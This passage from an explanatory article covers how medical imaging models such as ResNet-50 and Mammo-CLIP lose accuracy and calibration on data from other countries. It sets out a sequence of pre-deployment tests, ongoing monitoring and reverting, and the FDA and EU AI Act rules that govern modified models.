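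ResNet-50's AUROC fell to 0.568 on Chinese images, 0.547 on Indian images and 0.630 on British images. With the threshold set to clear 95% of healthy cases correctly, it detected 46.5% of cancers in the American images but only 11% to 14% in the others. Mammo-CLIP, one of the specialised models, did significantly better than ResNet-50 on the Chinese and Indian images, but its AUROC was still only 0.612 and 0.644. The in-distribution results may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same images to test the models and to decide when to stop training.

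Cancer was present in 40% of the American cases, 70% of the Chinese, 23% of the Indian and 16% of the British. That difference alone cannot explain the lower AUROCs, because AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is. However, the difference does affect calibration. Temperature scaling reduced Mammo-CLIP's ECE on the Chinese images from 0.400 to only 0.350. A temperature moves probabilities towards or away from 50%, but when a disease becomes more common, all the probabilities need to rise.

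### A sequence of tests

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Decide what the model's output will be used for, how costly each kind of mistake is, and what result would rule the model out. Do this before seeing any test results.
2. Check whether the test data could have been part of pre-training. DinoBloom's developers had used all three of the blood-cell study's target datasets, so good results on them would have been hard to interpret.
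3. Compare the fine-tuned model with the untouched model, if it can do the task, and with a linear probe. If fine-tuning helps only on ID data, the simpler model may be the better choice.
4. Hold out whole hospitals, regions or time periods. A random split puts images from the same scanner in both training and test data. Three hospitals also say little about a fourth, however many images each one supplies.
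5. Repeat the training with several seeds and look at the spread on shifted data. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, a measure of agreement with expert grades varied by only 0.009 between seeds on ID data but by 0.057 on data from another country.
6. Measure accuracy, a proper scoring rule and the cost of mistakes at the chosen threshold, for each important subgroup as well as overall.
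7. Test the complete system on labelled local cases. If the true sensitivity is 80%, estimating it with a standard error of 5 points takes 64 sick patients. If 2% of patients have the disease, that means labelling about 3,200 randomly chosen patients.

Local data may show that recalibration is not enough. In the retinopathy framework, sensitivity fell from 92.7% to 35.0% on the new dataset, and recalibration with local labels recovered only part of the lost grading performance. AUROC had also fallen from 0.984 to 0.795, a loss that changing the threshold or temperature cannot reverse.

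Confidence needs rechecking after every retraining, even if accuracy has not changed, because fine-tuning can change one without the other. The same applies after changes to the prompt or image processing. In the retinopathy study, leaving out a contrast-enhancement step reduced agreement with the expert grades on the new dataset from 0.455 to 0.326.

### Monitoring, abstaining and reverting

A model that passes these tests can become unreliable later. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical prediction models, reports that calibration often seemed to worsen over 12 to 36 months. But few of the studies it covers followed a model for more than a year, and one found that calibration stayed stable over about three years.

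Some warning signs can be detected without labels, such as a new scanner, a change in the average features or a sudden rise in positive predictions. But the relation between images and labels can change without producing these signs, so someone also has to check the true outcomes of a random sample of cases. The sample must include cases that the model classified as healthy, because that is where missed disease would be found.

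Suppose a model had an error rate of 10% in testing, and staff check 100 random cases a month. They could investigate whenever they find 19 or more errors. If the error rate is still 10%, they will find that many in about one month in 200. If it doubles to 20%, they have a 64% chance of noticing in the first month and an 87% chance within two months. A smaller increase would take longer to detect, or need a larger sample.

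Low confidence is a useful reason for a model to abstain, but it should not be the only one, because models can be confidently wrong under shift. A hospital could also send every image from an untested scanner to a radiologist, whatever the model's confidence. Conformal prediction can help identify uncertain cases, but its guarantee can also fail under shift.

The operator should also keep the previous version of the model, with its temperature and thresholds. Reverting to it helps if an update caused the problem. If the patients or the equipment have changed, the old version may fail too, so people need to be ready to do the task without the model.

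### Rules on modified models

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks.

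Similarly, once the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its duties for high-risk systems, such a system will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A hospital or company that makes such a change to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. Whether a round of fine-tuning counts therefore depends on its effects and on what the original assessment covered, not on how many weights it changed.
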